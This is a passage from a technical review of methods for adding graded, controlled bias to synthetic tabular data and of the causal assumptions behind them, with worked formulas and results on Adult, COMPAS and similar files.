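$$\text{gap}(\beta) = P(+ \mid \bar{g}) - (1-\beta)\,P(+ \mid g) = \text{gap}(0) + \beta\,P(+ \mid g)$$

The increase is β times the disadvantaged group's original rate, so the same β adds different amounts in different data. The next table shows the effect of applying a β of 0.5 to every woman in three of the files described earlier. The rates for the Dutch census and German Credit come from Le Quy and colleagues. For Adult, Žliobaitė's *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (2015) gives an overall high-income rate of 24.7% and a gap of 0.199 between men and women. YData's *census report* (2024), an automatic profile of 32,561 of the file's records, counts 10,771 women, or 33%. These figures imply that about 11% of the women and 31% of the men had high incomes.

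| Data | Women's favourable rate | Gap at β = 0 | Gap at β = 0.5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy table | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Adult | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Dutch census | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| German Credit | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The edit adds more than five times as much to the gap in German Credit as in Adult. A corrective method that does worse at a β of 0.5 on one file than on another may simply have had a larger gap to correct. The edit changes the ratio of favourable rates more consistently, multiplying it by 1 − β in any file. In the toy table, a β of 0.5 lowers the ratio from 0.54 to 0.27.

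With β limited to the range from 0 to 1, the gap can only grow, so such a benchmark can't contain less discrimination than the real records. To shrink the gap, the tester needs a negative β. In the toy table, a β of −0.85 raises the disadvantaged group's rate from 0.20 to 0.37 and closes the gap. The effect also depends on which outcome value the tester makes less likely. In COMPAS, the positive class is usually rearrest, so lowering its probability for Black defendants would improve their recorded outcomes.

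If the outcome has parents besides sex, the tester cuts the probability of a favourable outcome by the same fraction in every row for women. The formula for the gap still holds, because the women's overall rate is a weighted average of those rows. However, women with better chances lose more percentage points. If the cut is one half, a 90% chance drops to 45% and a 10% chance drops to 5%.

Real discrimination may instead harm only applicants near the acceptance threshold. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, model a decision-maker who scores each applicant on merit, adds a fixed bonus for men, subtracts the same amount for women and accepts everyone above a threshold. Women far above the threshold are still accepted. They consider this pattern consistent with experiments in social science. To reproduce it, a tester has to choose a separate cut to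 women's acceptance probability for each row of the probability table, with the largest cuts in the middle rows.

### Keeping the overall favourable rate fixed

The β edit also makes favourable outcomes rarer across the whole file. If the disadvantaged group's share of the records is $\pi$, the overall rate falls by $\pi\beta P(+ \mid g)$. In the toy table with groups of equal size, it drops from 0.285 to 0.235. The share of recorded outcomes matched by a rule that refuses everyone would therefore rise from 71.5% to 76.5%, although the rule is no better.

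Gaps are also hard to compare when favourable rates differ. Žliobaitė trained a logistic regression on half of Adult and applied it to the other half, varying only the score threshold for predicting a high income. The decision gap shrank towards zero as the model predicted a high income for nearly everyone or nearly no one, although it ranked people the same way throughout. In the same study, a naive Bayes classifier trained without the sex column had a decision gap of 0.109, compared with 0.199 in the data. But it predicted a high income for only 14.4% of people, when 24.7% actually had one. As a share of the largest gap possible at each rate, the classifier's gap was 51% and the data's was 54%, so most of the apparent improvement came from predicting a high income for fewer people.

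A tester who wants to vary only the gap can hold the overall rate $p$ fixed. For a target gap $\Delta$, the two groups' rates become

$$P'(+ \mid g) = p - (1-\pi)\Delta, \qquad P'(+ \mid \bar{g}) = p + \pi\Delta$$

The difference between these rates is $\Delta$, and their average, weighted by group size, is $p$. In the toy table with equal groups, a gap of 0.27 requires rates of 0.15 and 0.42, whereas the β edit gave 0.10 and 0.37. The formula divides the target gap between the two groups, so changing both probabilities does not insert the bias twice.

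Neither rate can go below 0 or above 1, which limits the target:

$$-\min\!\left(\frac{p}{\pi}, \frac{1-p}{1-\pi}\right) \le \Delta \le \min\!\left(\frac{p}{1-\pi}, \frac{1-p}{\pi}\right)$$

The upper limit is the maximum that Žliobaitė uses to normalise gaps. The gap reaches it when the other group gets favourable outcomes only after everyone in the advantaged group has one. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) gives the same limit and calls the gap divided by it the "normalized difference", which equals 1 at the worst possible discrimination. For the toy table with equal groups, the gap can range from −0.57 to 0.57. For Adult the upper limit is 0.37, at which 37% of men and no women would have high incomes. The β edit can raise the gap only to 0.31, the men's rate, because with β at 1 it takes every high income away from women but gives none to men.

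When the outcome has other parents, the tester can reach the new rates by rescaling rows. In the toy example, the women's rate has to fall from 0.20 to 0.15, so the tester multiplies the favourable probability in each of their rows by 0.75. The men's rate has to rise from 0.37 to 0.42. Multiplying their favourable probabilities could push one that was already close to 1 above 1, so it is safer to multiply their unfavourable probabilities by 0.58/0.63, or about 0.92.

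The fixed-rate edit is the reverse of a corrective method called massaging. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, remove a gap from training data by changing $M$ unfavourable labels to favourable in the disadvantaged group and $M$ favourable labels to unfavourable in the other, where

$$M = \text{gap} \times \frac{N_g\, N_{\bar{g}}}{N}$$

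and $N_g$, $N_{\bar{g}}$ and $N$ are the numbers of people in each group and in total. In their example, four of five male job applicants and two of five female ones succeeded, which is a gap of 0.40. The formula gives an $M$ of 1, and after that single exchange three applicants of each sex have succeeded. Undoing the exchange would put the gap back. The two procedures do differ in whom they affect. Massaging relabels the people whom a classifier places closest to the borderline, while an edited table changes outcomes at random among all the people in a row.

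Which edit is more realistic depends on whether the opportunities that women lose go to men. Kamiran and Calders assume a fixed overall rate because a bank may have a limited number of loans and a university a limited number of places. A man then gets the loan or place that a woman loses, as in the fixed-rate edit. The β edit better fits a lender who approves everyone judged good enough and wrongly refuses some women, without lending more to men. Žliobaitė and colleagues make a similar distinction between scholarships, where a committee ranks all applications after a deadline, and credit, where applicants arrive one at a time.

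### Gaps that run through another attribute

Both edits assume that the outcome's table has separate rows for women and men. Often it doesn't, as in the loan network, where sex is linked to repayment only through occupation. If $R$ is the attribute in between, with $R=1$ for a salaried job, each group's favourable rate is

$$P(+ \mid s) = P(+ \mid R{=}0) + P(R{=}1 \mid s)\,\big[P(+ \mid R{=}1) - P(+ \mid R{=}0)\big]$$

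Subtracting the women's rate from the men's leaves the product of two differences:

$$\text{gap} = \big[P(R{=}1 \mid \bar{g}) - P(R{=}1 \mid g)\big] \times \big[P(+ \mid R{=}1) - P(+ \mid R{=}0)\big]$$

Suppose that 60% of men and 30% of women have a salaried job ($R$), and that the favourable rate is 50% with such a job and 10% without. The favourable rate is then 34% for men and 22% for women. The gap of 0.12 is the difference in salaried employment (0.3) multiplied by the difference in favourable rates between those with and without a salaried job (0.4). The calculation requires only that sex and the outcome are conditionally independent given $R$, so it also holds if the arrow between sex and $R$ is reversed.

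The tester can change either factor. To double the gap by editing the outcome's table, the tester could raise the favourable rate for salaried people from 50% to 90%. This also helps many men and women whom the tester did not intend to affect, and with groups of equal size it raises the overall rate from 28% to 46%. The tester could instead edit the table for jobs so that 75% of men and 15% of women are salaried. This also doubles the gap, but the overall rate stays at 28%, and people with the same job have the same chances as before. The factor left unchanged limits the gap. If the difference between the shares of men and women in salaried jobs stays at 0.3, the gap cannot exceed 0.3, however strongly jobs affect outcomes.

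For an attribute with more than two values, the gap is a sum over those values:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_r \big[P(r \mid \bar{g}) - P(r \mid g)\big]\, P(+ \mid r)$$

Žliobaitė and colleagues use a sum of this kind in an invented example about university admissions. Medicine accepts 20% of its applicants and computer science 40%, regardless of sex, but 80% of the women and only 20% of the men apply to medicine. The university therefore accepts 36% of the men and 24% of the women. The gap of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 comes entirely from the choice of programme.

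They then add a direct effect, which lowers the acceptance rate within each programme by five points for women and raises it by five points for men. The overall gap grows to 0.22, of which 0.12 comes from the choice of programme and 0.10 from unequal treatment within programmes. (Whether the first part counts as discrimination is a separate question.) A tester can set the two parts independently, but they can also cancel each other out. Žliobaitė and colleagues generated records for 10,000 men and 10,000 women with these acceptance rates and varied the share of women who applied to medicine. At one extreme, all the women apply to computer science, which accepts 35% of them, and all the men apply to medicine, which accepts 25% of them. The overall gap is then −0.10, in favour of women, even though women's acceptance rate is ten points lower than men's within each programme. Their paper also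 uses β, but for the strength of the association between sex and choice of programme, on a scale from −1 to 1.

### Lowering the wives' incomes in Adult

In the network that Cardoso and colleagues learned from Adult, the income table has rows for education and relationship but not for sex, so they could not apply the basic edit to women as a group. Instead, they lowered the probability of a high income in the rows for wives, in steps of 10% of the original value until it reached zero. For wives who left school in 10th grade, the probability goes from 0.100 to 0.090, then 0.080, and so on. Editing the table for sex would have changed how many women the file contains or which relationship categories they fall into, but not the incomes within each category.

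The first step creates almost no disadvantage. For wives with a high-school education, it lowers the probability from 0.343 to 0.309, just below the 0.311 for comparable husbands. Wives with at most four years of schooling start with a probability of zero, so the edit has no effect on them at any β.

The edit also misses most women. YData counts 1,568 wives among the 32,561 people in its profile, which is about 15% of the women. Single, divorced and widowed women keep their original chances. By the sum over categories, cutting the wives' rows by β widens the outcome gap by

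$$\beta \times 0.146 \times P(\text{high income} \mid \text{wife})$$

If high-school graduates were typical of all wives, a β of 0.5 would add 2.5 percentage points to the gap. Applying the same cut to all women would add nearly six points. Even a β of 1 could not raise the gap above 0.31, the men's rate, because the women's rate cannot fall below zero.

Husbands make up about 61% of the men, so a one-point change in their high-income rate moves the gap about four times as far as a one-point change in the rate for wives. Small edits to the rows for husbands would therefore produce a large gap, but they would represent discrimination in favour of married men. To represent discrimination against women in general, the tester can force an arrow from sex to income, as described in the previous section, and then lower the high-income rate in the rows for women in every relationship category.

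### Weights on hidden variables

Barbierato, Della Vedova and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Controlling Bias and Fairness in Synthetic Data Generation*, set the dependence without probability tables. They also draw a graph with arrows and no cycles, but they give each attribute a hidden numerical variable. Its value is a weighted sum of its parents' hidden values plus a random draw from a normal distribution. The user sets one weight for each arrow. To produce the final records, the program cuts each hidden variable into categories at points that give each category the share of people the user specified.

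Describing a network with hidden variables takes far fewer numbers than describing it with conditional probability tables. Barbierato and colleagues give the example of a loan network with 12 attributes and 17 arrows. The tables need 185 probabilities, including 18 for education alone, which has three levels and two parents with three values each. With hidden variables, the network needs 29 numbers, made up of 17 weights and 12 variances, one for the random part of each attribute. This leaves out the shares of the categories, which Barbierato and colleagues made equal in their experiments. A tester who wants realistic shares has to supply another 19 numbers, for a total of 48. The comparison applies when somebody fills in the tables by hand. When a program fills them by counting real records, the extra probabilities require more data but no more work from the tester.

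The method keeps the overall favourable rate fixed. When the tester strengthens an arrow, the program moves the cutting points so that each category keeps its share.

The weight of an arrow does not state the gap, though. Take the simplest graph, with one arrow from sex to the outcome, two equally common values for each and variances of 1. A standard result for normal distributions then gives

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\arctan(w)}{90^\circ}$$

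where $w$ is the weight. A weight of 1 produces a gap of 0.50, which is larger than the outcome gap in any of the four datasets in this field's usual collection, and a gap of 0.10 requires a weight of only 0.16. If the outcome gets a second parent, independent of sex and also with a weight of 1, the gap from sex falls from 0.50 to 0.39, although the weight on its arrow hasn't changed.

The main limitation of this design is that the user sets the weights rather than deriving them from real records, so the synthetic applicants may not resemble any actual population. Such data can show how a corrective method responds to a stronger dependence, but they cannot represent a bank's customers.

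Using a weight also puts the categories in order, because each one is an interval on a number line. Education and income have a natural order, but for marital status or living area the user has to choose one, and the choice affects the results. If the order is single, married, widowed, an arrow from marital status to the outcome makes the favourable rate rise or fall steadily in that order, so married people can never have the highest or lowest rate. Moving "married" to one end fixes this, but the new order may be wrong for another arrow from the same attribute. A probability table has no such restriction. It can also represent a gap that exists only among, for example, casual workers, whereas a weight applies to everyone.

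In comments the journal published, a reviewer asked Barbierato and colleagues to specify what "biased" and "unbiased" mean in different contexts and to explain how users should add bias to their own problems. The published paper defines bias very broadly, as the influence of some variables in a dataset on others. By that definition, an arrow from education to income counts as bias just as much as an arrow from sex to income.

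*Bias on Demand* (Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) describes a generator that also works from equations rather than records, but has separate settings for different sources of bias. One setting lowers the disadvantaged group's actual resources, such as salary. Another leaves resources equal but makes the recorded measure of them too low, and a third makes the recorded outcome too low. The generator can also leave out some of the disadvantaged group's records. A β edit would represent all of these the same way, as a lower probability in a table.

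Baumann and colleagues also call several of these settings β, but each is an amount subtracted from a hidden score, so the resulting gap depends on how widely the scores vary. If two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores and the cut-off is at the overall mean, subtracting 1 from one group's scores gives a gap of 0.38 between the groups' shares above the cut-off when the standard deviation is 1, and 0.20 when it is 2.

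### Measuring the gap in the generated records

Whichever method they use, testers should calculate the outcome gap in every file they generate, including the one with no added bias, and report it next to the setting that produced it. They should also report each group's favourable rate, so that readers can work out the ratio between the two rates and, given the group sizes, the overall rate. A correlation table is not a good substitute for these figures. In the loan data that Barbierato and colleagues made discriminatory, men and women had very different approval rates, although the correlations between the sensitive attributes and approval were not especially large.

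The measured gap will differ slightly from the intended one by chance. With 5,000 people in each group and true rates of 0.37 and 0.10, the gap's standard error is 0.8 percentage points, so a result between 0.25 and 0.29 is consistent with a target of 0.27. A larger difference suggests a mistake, such as a reversed outcome code or an edit to rows that apply to few people.

It is usually simpler to choose the gap first and work back to β. For an edit that covers the whole disadvantaged group,

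$$\beta = \frac{\Delta - \text{gap}(0)}{P(+ \mid g)}$$

For a gap of 0.40, this gives a β of 0.31 in the Dutch census and 0.50 in German Credit. In Adult the required β is greater than 1, so no valid β can produce that gap.

Cardoso and colleagues report β and the decision gaps of classifiers trained on the edited data and tested on the original records, but not the outcome gaps in the edited data. The two gaps can differ greatly. For Adult with a β of 0.5, the decision gap was 0.581, nearly twice the highest outcome gap that the edit to the wives' rows could create. For COMPAS, the decision gap stayed close to 0.12 at every β, which Cardoso and colleagues attribute to the classifiers being much the same each time. Without the outcome gaps, a reader cannot tell whether the edit changed the COMPAS records very little or the classifiers did not learn the change.

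## When an arrow in the network can be read as a cause

The edits described so far work whether or not the arrows in a network stand for causes, because the program only multiplies probabilities. Reading an arrow as a cause adds a claim about what would happen if somebody changed one attribute and let the others change in response. Cardoso and colleagues say they learn a network "to study causal relationships between the variables". Only some questions about discrimination depend on the causal claim, and the records alone are seldom enough to tell whether it is true.

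### Three explanations for one link

Take the earlier example in which 60% of the men and 30% of the women have a salaried job. Among 1,000 people, half of them women, there are then 300 salaried men, 200 other men, 150 salaried women and 350 other women. At least three models produce these counts:

- Sex affects the job. The program draws sex first, with equal chances, and then gives men a salaried job with probability 0.6 and women with probability 0.3.
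- The job affects sex. The program gives 45% of people a salaried job, then makes 67% of the salaried people and 36% of the others men.
- A hidden attribute affects both. Half the people have it, and of these 75% are men and 75% have a salaried job. In the other half, 25% are men and 15% have a salaried job. Within each half, sex and job are independent.

In the model with a hidden attribute, the share of salaried men is (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15)/2 = 0.30, exactly as in the file. More records would not help distinguish the three models, since all three would produce them in the same proportions.

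Knowledge from outside the data can help determine whether an arrow represents a cause. A person's sex precedes their first job, so we can reject a model in which the job affects sex. A hidden common cause of sex and occupation is also hard to imagine. A hidden common cause involving race is easier to imagine, because a family's history can influence both how a form records a child's race and which schools the child attends. A network learned only from recorded attributes has no node for such a cause, so the program draws an arrow between the two effects instead.

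### Markov equivalence

Adding a third attribute sometimes settles a direction. If sex ($S$) has a link to the job ($R$), the job has a link to repayment ($Y$), and sex has no direct link to repayment, the arrows can point in four ways:

| Graph | What it implies |
|---|---|
| $S \to R \to Y$ | $S$ and $Y$ are independent given $R$ |
| $S \leftarrow R \leftarrow Y$ | $S$ and $Y$ are independent given $R$ |
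| $S \leftarrow R \to Y$ | $S$ and $Y$ are independent given $R$ |
| $S \to R \leftarrow Y$ | $S$ and $Y$ are independent, but usually not given $R$ |

The top three graphs can represent exactly the same distributions, because the rules of probability turn each of their formulas into the others:

$$P(S)\,P(R \mid S)\,P(Y \mid R) = P(Y)\,P(R \mid Y)\,P(S \mid R) = P(R)\,P(S \mid R)\,P(Y \mid R)$$

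Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are Markov equivalent. The graph in the bottom row, where two arrows meet at $R$, is different. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who has either savings or a guarantor, and the two are unrelated among applicants. Among approved borrowers, anyone without savings must have a guarantor, so the two become related once the tester looks only at approvals. (A file that contains only approved borrowers would show this link even though neither attribute affects the other.)

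By a standard result, two graphs are Markov equivalent if they link the same pairs of attributes and have the same cases of two unlinked attributes pointing to a third. The 25 possible graphs on three attributes fall into 11 equivalence classes. One class contains all six graphs that link every pair, so if sex also has a direct link to repayment, the records give no evidence about the direction of any of the three arrows.

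BIC gives Markov-equivalent graphs the same score, so hill climbing has to break ties arbitrarily, for example by column order.

Equivalent networks produce the same records until someone edits them. Suppose a tester wants a file in which 80% of the people are women. If the arrow runs from sex to job, raising the share of women lowers the share of salaried people from 45% to 36%. If the arrow is reversed, the tester has to edit the table for sex given job, which leaves the share of salaried people at 45%. Editing the outcome's table is safer if the outcome has no outgoing arrows, because no other attribute changes.

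### The published networks for Adult

Several research groups have learned networks from the Adult census file, and Cardoso and colleagues and Le Quy and colleagues both found a direct link between education and income. Their agreement covers the link but not its direction, because Le Quy and colleagues allowed no arrows out of income. Any arrow between education and income therefore had to point at income.

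DataSynthesizer has no single Adult network to compare with these. Ping, Stoyanovich and Howe explain in *DataSynthesizer* that the program picks the first attribute at random, so the arrows into income depend on when it enters the graph. Income has no parents if it enters first and, under the default settings, four if it enters last. The program also uses half of its privacy budget to randomise the connections, according to *RDS Lab7*, course slides from Data, Responsibly.

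*PreFair* (Pujol, Gilad and Machanavajjhala, 2022) shows a fourth network, which the private method MST learned from six of the Adult attributes. The network links sex directly to income.

| Adult network | Direct links to income that the paper names | What determines the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cardoso and colleagues | Education, relationship | Search score and tie-breaking |
| Le Quy and colleagues | Education | Income may not have outgoing arrows |
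| DataSynthesizer | Vary from run to run | Order in which attributes enter the graph |
| MST example in *PreFair* | Sex | Order in which the program samples attributes |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers prepared the file. Le Quy and colleagues reduced education to high or low and relationship to married or other, while Cardoso and colleagues kept finer categories. The result also depends on the choice of file. In a larger census file from 1994 and 1995 with the same income threshold, Le Quy and colleagues found that income depends directly on sex, occupation and weeks worked.

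Some arrows make no sense as causes. Cardoso and colleagues name age as the one independent attribute in their network, so sex must have an arrow pointing into it from another attribute. Le Quy and colleagues' network has an arrow from sex to race. A person's sex does not cause their race, and the arrow reflects only that the share of women in this dataset differs between white and non-white people.

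### Changing sex alone, or sex and what follows from it

Whether an arrow represents a cause affects how a tester can interpret a test of a decision rule. A lender that approves everyone with a salaried job passes a test that changes only the sex in each record, because no decision changes. In the population above, the tester can instead change the sex and then draw a new job from the table for the new sex. The lender then approves 60% of the people when they are recorded as men and 30% when they are recorded as women, a gap of 30 percentage points.

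The program computes this 0.3 from the table whichever explanation of the link is true. It equals the real effect of sex on approval only if sex affects the job and nothing hidden affects both:

| Quantity | Sex affects job | Job affects sex | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing sex while the job stays the same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True effect of sex, including its effect on the job | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
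| Decision gap between men and women | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Changing sex alone shows whether the lender uses sex in its decisions, which, as *DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) explains, is roughly the question in a claim of direct discrimination, or disparate treatment. The decision gap is the starting point for a claim of disparate impact, where a neutral rule excludes one group more often and the lender may then try to justify the rule. The women don't have to show why fewer of them have salaried jobs, so neither test needs a causal graph.

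Changing sex and resampling the job answers the broader moral question of how much worse off the applicants are at this lender because of everything that follows from being a woman. Finding a disadvantage doesn't establish who is responsible for it, since it may have arisen at school or with employers, long before the loan application.

Resampling also cannot establish how a change of sex would affect a particular person's approval. If the tester relabels every man as a woman and draws a new job for each at random, 42% of the men lose their approval and 12% gain one. Under a different model, a man without a salaried job would not have had one as a woman either, and 30% of the men lose approval while none gain it. Both models fit the table and give an average gap of 0.3.

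A tester can change sex alone without a model of the population, but this can create records that never occur. If the tester changes a woman to a man in the Adult dataset and leaves the relationship as "wife", the classifier receives a combination that was almost absent from its training data, and its output may be close to arbitrary.

### DECAF: deleting arrows during generation

A tester who trusts a graph can also use it to remove a dependence. DECAF (2021) does this with neural networks instead of probability tables. Each attribute has its own small network, called a generator, which produces a value from the values of the attribute's parents and random noise. Another network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the finished records from real ones, and the generators improve until it no longer can.

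After training, the user chooses which arrows to delete. To delete the arrow from sex to income, the program gives the income generator a substitute value for sex, such as one drawn at random or "male" for everyone. The record keeps the person's original sex. Because the deletion happens after training, one trained model can produce several files that meet different criteria.

Van Breugel and colleagues define synthetic data as fair if the best possible classifier trained on them would be fair when applied to *real* people. They consider three criteria, which all have the form

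$$P(\hat{Y} \mid S=g, E=e) = P(\hat{Y} \mid S=\bar{g}, E=e)$$

where $E$ is a set of attributes that may legitimately explain a difference. If $E$ is empty, the decision gap has to be zero (demographic parity). If $E$ contains every attribute except the protected one, the classifier only has to ignore the protected attribute (fairness through unawareness). Anything in between is conditional fairness.

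Each criterion determines which arrows to delete. For unawareness, the program deletes any arrow between sex and the outcome. If both have arrows into a third attribute, it also deletes one of those, because a classifier that sees the third attribute could otherwise use sex to improve its guess. For demographic parity, it cuts the outcome's links to every attribute that depends on sex and that the best classifier would use. In the chain from sex to job to repayment, unawareness requires no deletion, but demographic parity requires deleting the arrow from job to repayment, which leaves no attribute that helps a classifier predict repayment.

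The results on Adult, averaged over ten runs, show the same trade-off. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks people by income, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training data | Shift when only sex changes | Decision gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.116 | 0.180 | 0.807 |
| DECAF, nothing deleted | 0.152 | 0.198 | 0.781 |
| DECAF, unawareness | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.765 |
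| DECAF, conditional fairness | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.769 |
| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.672 |

Deleting only the arrow from sex to income, as unawareness requires, removed almost three quarters of the decision gap. That result depends on the graph, which van Breugel and colleagues took from an earlier study. The network that Cardoso and colleagues learned has no arrow from sex to income, so there would have been nothing to delete.

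In a second experiment, van Breugel and colleagues edited a credit approval file so that members of one ethnic group were refused with probability β, much like the β edit described earlier, and trained DECAF on the altered records. When DECAF deleted no arrows, classifiers trained on its synthetic data became worse at ranking real applicants as β rose. Deleting arrows improved the classifiers, which then also outperformed those trained on data from FairGAN, an earlier generator of fair data. This test favoured DECAF, because the experimenters had added the same arrow that DECAF then deleted.

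Unawareness and demographic parity don't require the arrows to point the right way, provided the graph has the right independences. Some causal definitions of fairness need the correct arrow directions. They would also require correcting for hidden common causes, which van Breugel and colleagues say is "not generally possible".

### PreFair: blocking paths under differential privacy

*PreFair* (2022) combines a similar idea with differential privacy. The user sorts attributes into protected ones, outcomes and admissible ones, meaning attributes that a decision-maker may use even if they depend on a protected attribute. The criterion, justifiable fairness, comes from earlier work on repairing databases. It requires that

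$$P(Y \mid do(S=g),\, do(K=k)) = P(Y \mid do(S=\bar{g}),\, do(K=k))$$

for every set $K$ that includes all the admissible attributes. The notation $do(S=g)$ means that someone sets $S$ to $g$ from outside, which cuts the arrows into $S$. A graph satisfies the criterion if every directed path from a protected attribute to the outcome passes through an admissible one. In the chain, the path from sex to job to repayment is acceptable if the job is admissible and unacceptable if it isn't.

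Pujol and colleagues apply this to MST. The links in MST's tree have no direction until the program samples the attributes in some order, so the path condition has to hold for every possible order. They prove that finding the fair tree that keeps the most information is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their practical algorithm lets outcomes connect only to admissible attributes or to other outcomes, and otherwise adds the strongest available links. In one small example, the links it keeps have a total weight of 24, while those in the best fair tree have a total weight of 30.

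They trained neural networks on the output and tested them on the real records. With an ε of 1, the results as a percentage of those for ordinary MST data were:

| File | Accuracy | Decision gap | Gap among people with equal admissible attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 99.8% | 64.4% | 64.8% |
| COMPAS | 86.2% | 66.2% | 50.0% |
| Larger census file | 99.6% | 62.5% | 22.5% |

For COMPAS, the reported medians over ten runs show a bigger drop in the decision gap, from 0.25 to 0.075. The gap among people with equal admissible attributes should be zero in the synthetic distribution. It may persist here because the classifiers learned from finite samples and were then tested on real people's records.

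Pujol and colleagues use causal notation but say that they do not impose any causal structure. PreFair guarantees that the outcome in the synthetic records is independent of the protected attributes given the admissible ones. It does not explain why the groups differ in the real records. The user's list of admissible attributes therefore matters more than the direction of any arrow. For COMPAS, the list contains the number of prior offences and whether the charge is a felony or a misdemeanour. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the number of prior offences reflects that discrimination, and PreFair leaves it in the synthetic data.

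### Can a program find the causes?

Both methods need a graph, which DECAF takes from an expert or from causal discovery, the search for causal arrows in data. Later work has examined how far to trust discovered graphs. In *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, Zanna and Sano (2025) tested seven discovery methods on artificial data whose true graph they knew. The graph had the 15 attributes of Adult and 28 arrows they chose themselves, including direct ones from sex and race to income. They added noise, replaced 5% of the values in each categorical attribute with wrong ones, and let a hidden attribute representing social privilege influence education, capital gains, working hours and income.

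| Method | Arrows proposed | Share correct | Direct arrows into income from sex, race or age |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC (independence tests) | 33 | 35% | None |
| GES (score-based search) | 44 | 37% | None |
| NOTEARS (continuous optimisation) | 27 | 4% | None |
| DAGMA (continuous optimisation) | 50 | 14% | None |
| Language model, every pair | 69 | 33% | Sex, race and, wrongly, age |
| Language model, breadth-first | 64 | 33% | Sex, race and, wrongly, age |
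| Zanna and Sano's method | 17 | 79% | Sex and race |

All four purely statistical methods missed both direct arrows. Direct effects made up only 7% of the total influence of the sensitive attributes in the true graph, so GES's failure is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which score-based selection drops a weak direct arrow. NOTEARS and DAGMA found no valid path from sex, race or age to income. GES came fairly close to the true total effect, but most of the paths in its graph were spurious, so an auditor who checked only the total would have been falsely reassured.

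Zanna and Sano's method combines statistical measures with questions to a language model about which attribute affects which. The few arrows it proposed were usually right, but it missed more than half of the true ones. The comparison favours this method partly because Zanna and Sano tuned its settings and reported the best configurations. They also based the true graph on the fairness literature, which was probably in the language model's training data, so the model may have reproduced the expected answers for attributes called "sex" and "income" without learning much from the data being tested. A stronger model would make this problem worse. The experiment also can't isolate the damage done by the hidden common cause, because the same data contained the noise and the wrong values.

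### Whether race or sex can be a cause at all

Some critics reject the causal reading even if the graph fits perfectly. The statistician Paul Holland summarised one position in 1986 as "no causation without manipulation". Nobody can randomly assign people a race or sex, so on this view a claim about the effect of either has no clear meaning.

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann made a different objection in 2020. An arrow from sex to occupation implies that the two are separate and that one produces the other. If being steered into certain jobs is part of what it means to be a woman in a given society, sex isn't a separate attribute that a tester can change while holding everything else fixed. In Adult, for example, a wife is a woman by definition, so the link between sex and the relationship category "wife" isn't a causal effect in either direction.

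The way researchers code race adds a practical difficulty. Le Quy and colleagues merge the Black, Asian and Pacific Islander, American Indian and "other" categories of the Adult dataset into "non-white". Changing a record from "white" to "non-white" can then mean several different changes, and its estimated effect depends on the mix of groups in the data.

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, replies that something can be a cause even if nobody can manipulate it. That answers Holland, but it doesn't help if the graph has split one thing into two. James Greiner and Donald Rubin propose studying *perceived* race or sex, which an experimenter can manipulate. The résumé experiment with Black-sounding and white-sounding names did this, and a tester can do the same with a program by changing the sex field in a loan application. Such tests are well defined, but they capture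 only how the decision-maker reacts to that signal. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggest treating race as a bundle of components, such as neighbourhood, dialect and schooling, some of which can change separately. A tester could then measure the effect of neighbourhood on a loan decision without saying what the effect of race as a whole would be.

These objections matter most for the test that changes sex and resamples the job, when the tester presents the result as what would have happened to the same people had they been men. They don't affect the decision gap of 0.3, which is calculated using only the observed shares of men and women with salaried jobs. They also don't affect benchmarks in which the experimenter chooses the size of the outcome gap, because that size is already known.

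## Experiments that train fairness methods on data with graded bias

To compare corrective methods, Cardoso and colleagues learned networks from the Adult file, the Dutch census file and COMPAS, edited them, and drew training files from the edited networks. They raised β from 0 to 1 and repeated every experiment 30 times. They trained a C4.5 decision tree on each training file and tested it on the original records. A C4.5 tree splits people by one attribute at a time and predicts the majority outcome in each final group, or leaf.

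They had learned the networks from these same records, so the test is slightly easier than one on new people. The paper also doesn't show how much results varied between runs. It reports only that most confidence intervals "ranged between 90% and 95%", which sounds like a confidence level rather than a width. Differences of about a percentage point between methods may therefore be noise.

### The corrective methods

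As a baseline, Cardoso and colleagues only removed the protected attribute. Most of the methods they compared with it change the training data before a decision tree is trained on it.

Massaging, described earlier, swaps the labels of people near the borderline until the groups' favourable rates match.

Reweighting leaves the labels alone and gives each record a weight:

$$w(s,y) = \frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)}$$

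Each record's weight is the share of people with its group and outcome that the file would contain if group and outcome were independent, divided by their actual share. In the earlier toy table, each group has 100 people, and 37 of the advantaged and 20 of the disadvantaged have the favourable outcome. Under independence, 28.5 people in each group would have it, so a record with the favourable outcome gets a weight of 1.43 in the disadvantaged group and 0.77 in the advantaged group.

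Uniform sampling aims for the same balance by duplicating and deleting randomly chosen records. On Adult, its decision gaps were within 0.003 of those from reweighting at every β. Preferential sampling also duplicates and deletes records, but it chooses them using a classifier's ranking, as massaging does.

Data repair changes the other attributes. If women in the file work fewer hours than men, the program shifts both groups' recorded hours towards a common distribution, so that hours carry less information about sex. The repair level sets how far the values shift, and Cardoso and colleagues tried levels of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

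They also tested classifiers by Zafar and colleagues, which limit discrimination during training instead of changing the file.

### Results on Adult and the Dutch census

Each cell gives the decision gap on the real records, followed by the accuracy.

| Adult | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex removed only | 0.162 / 84.5% | 0.280 / 82.9% | 0.581 / 72.9% | 0.592 / 72.6% | 0.602 / 72.3% |
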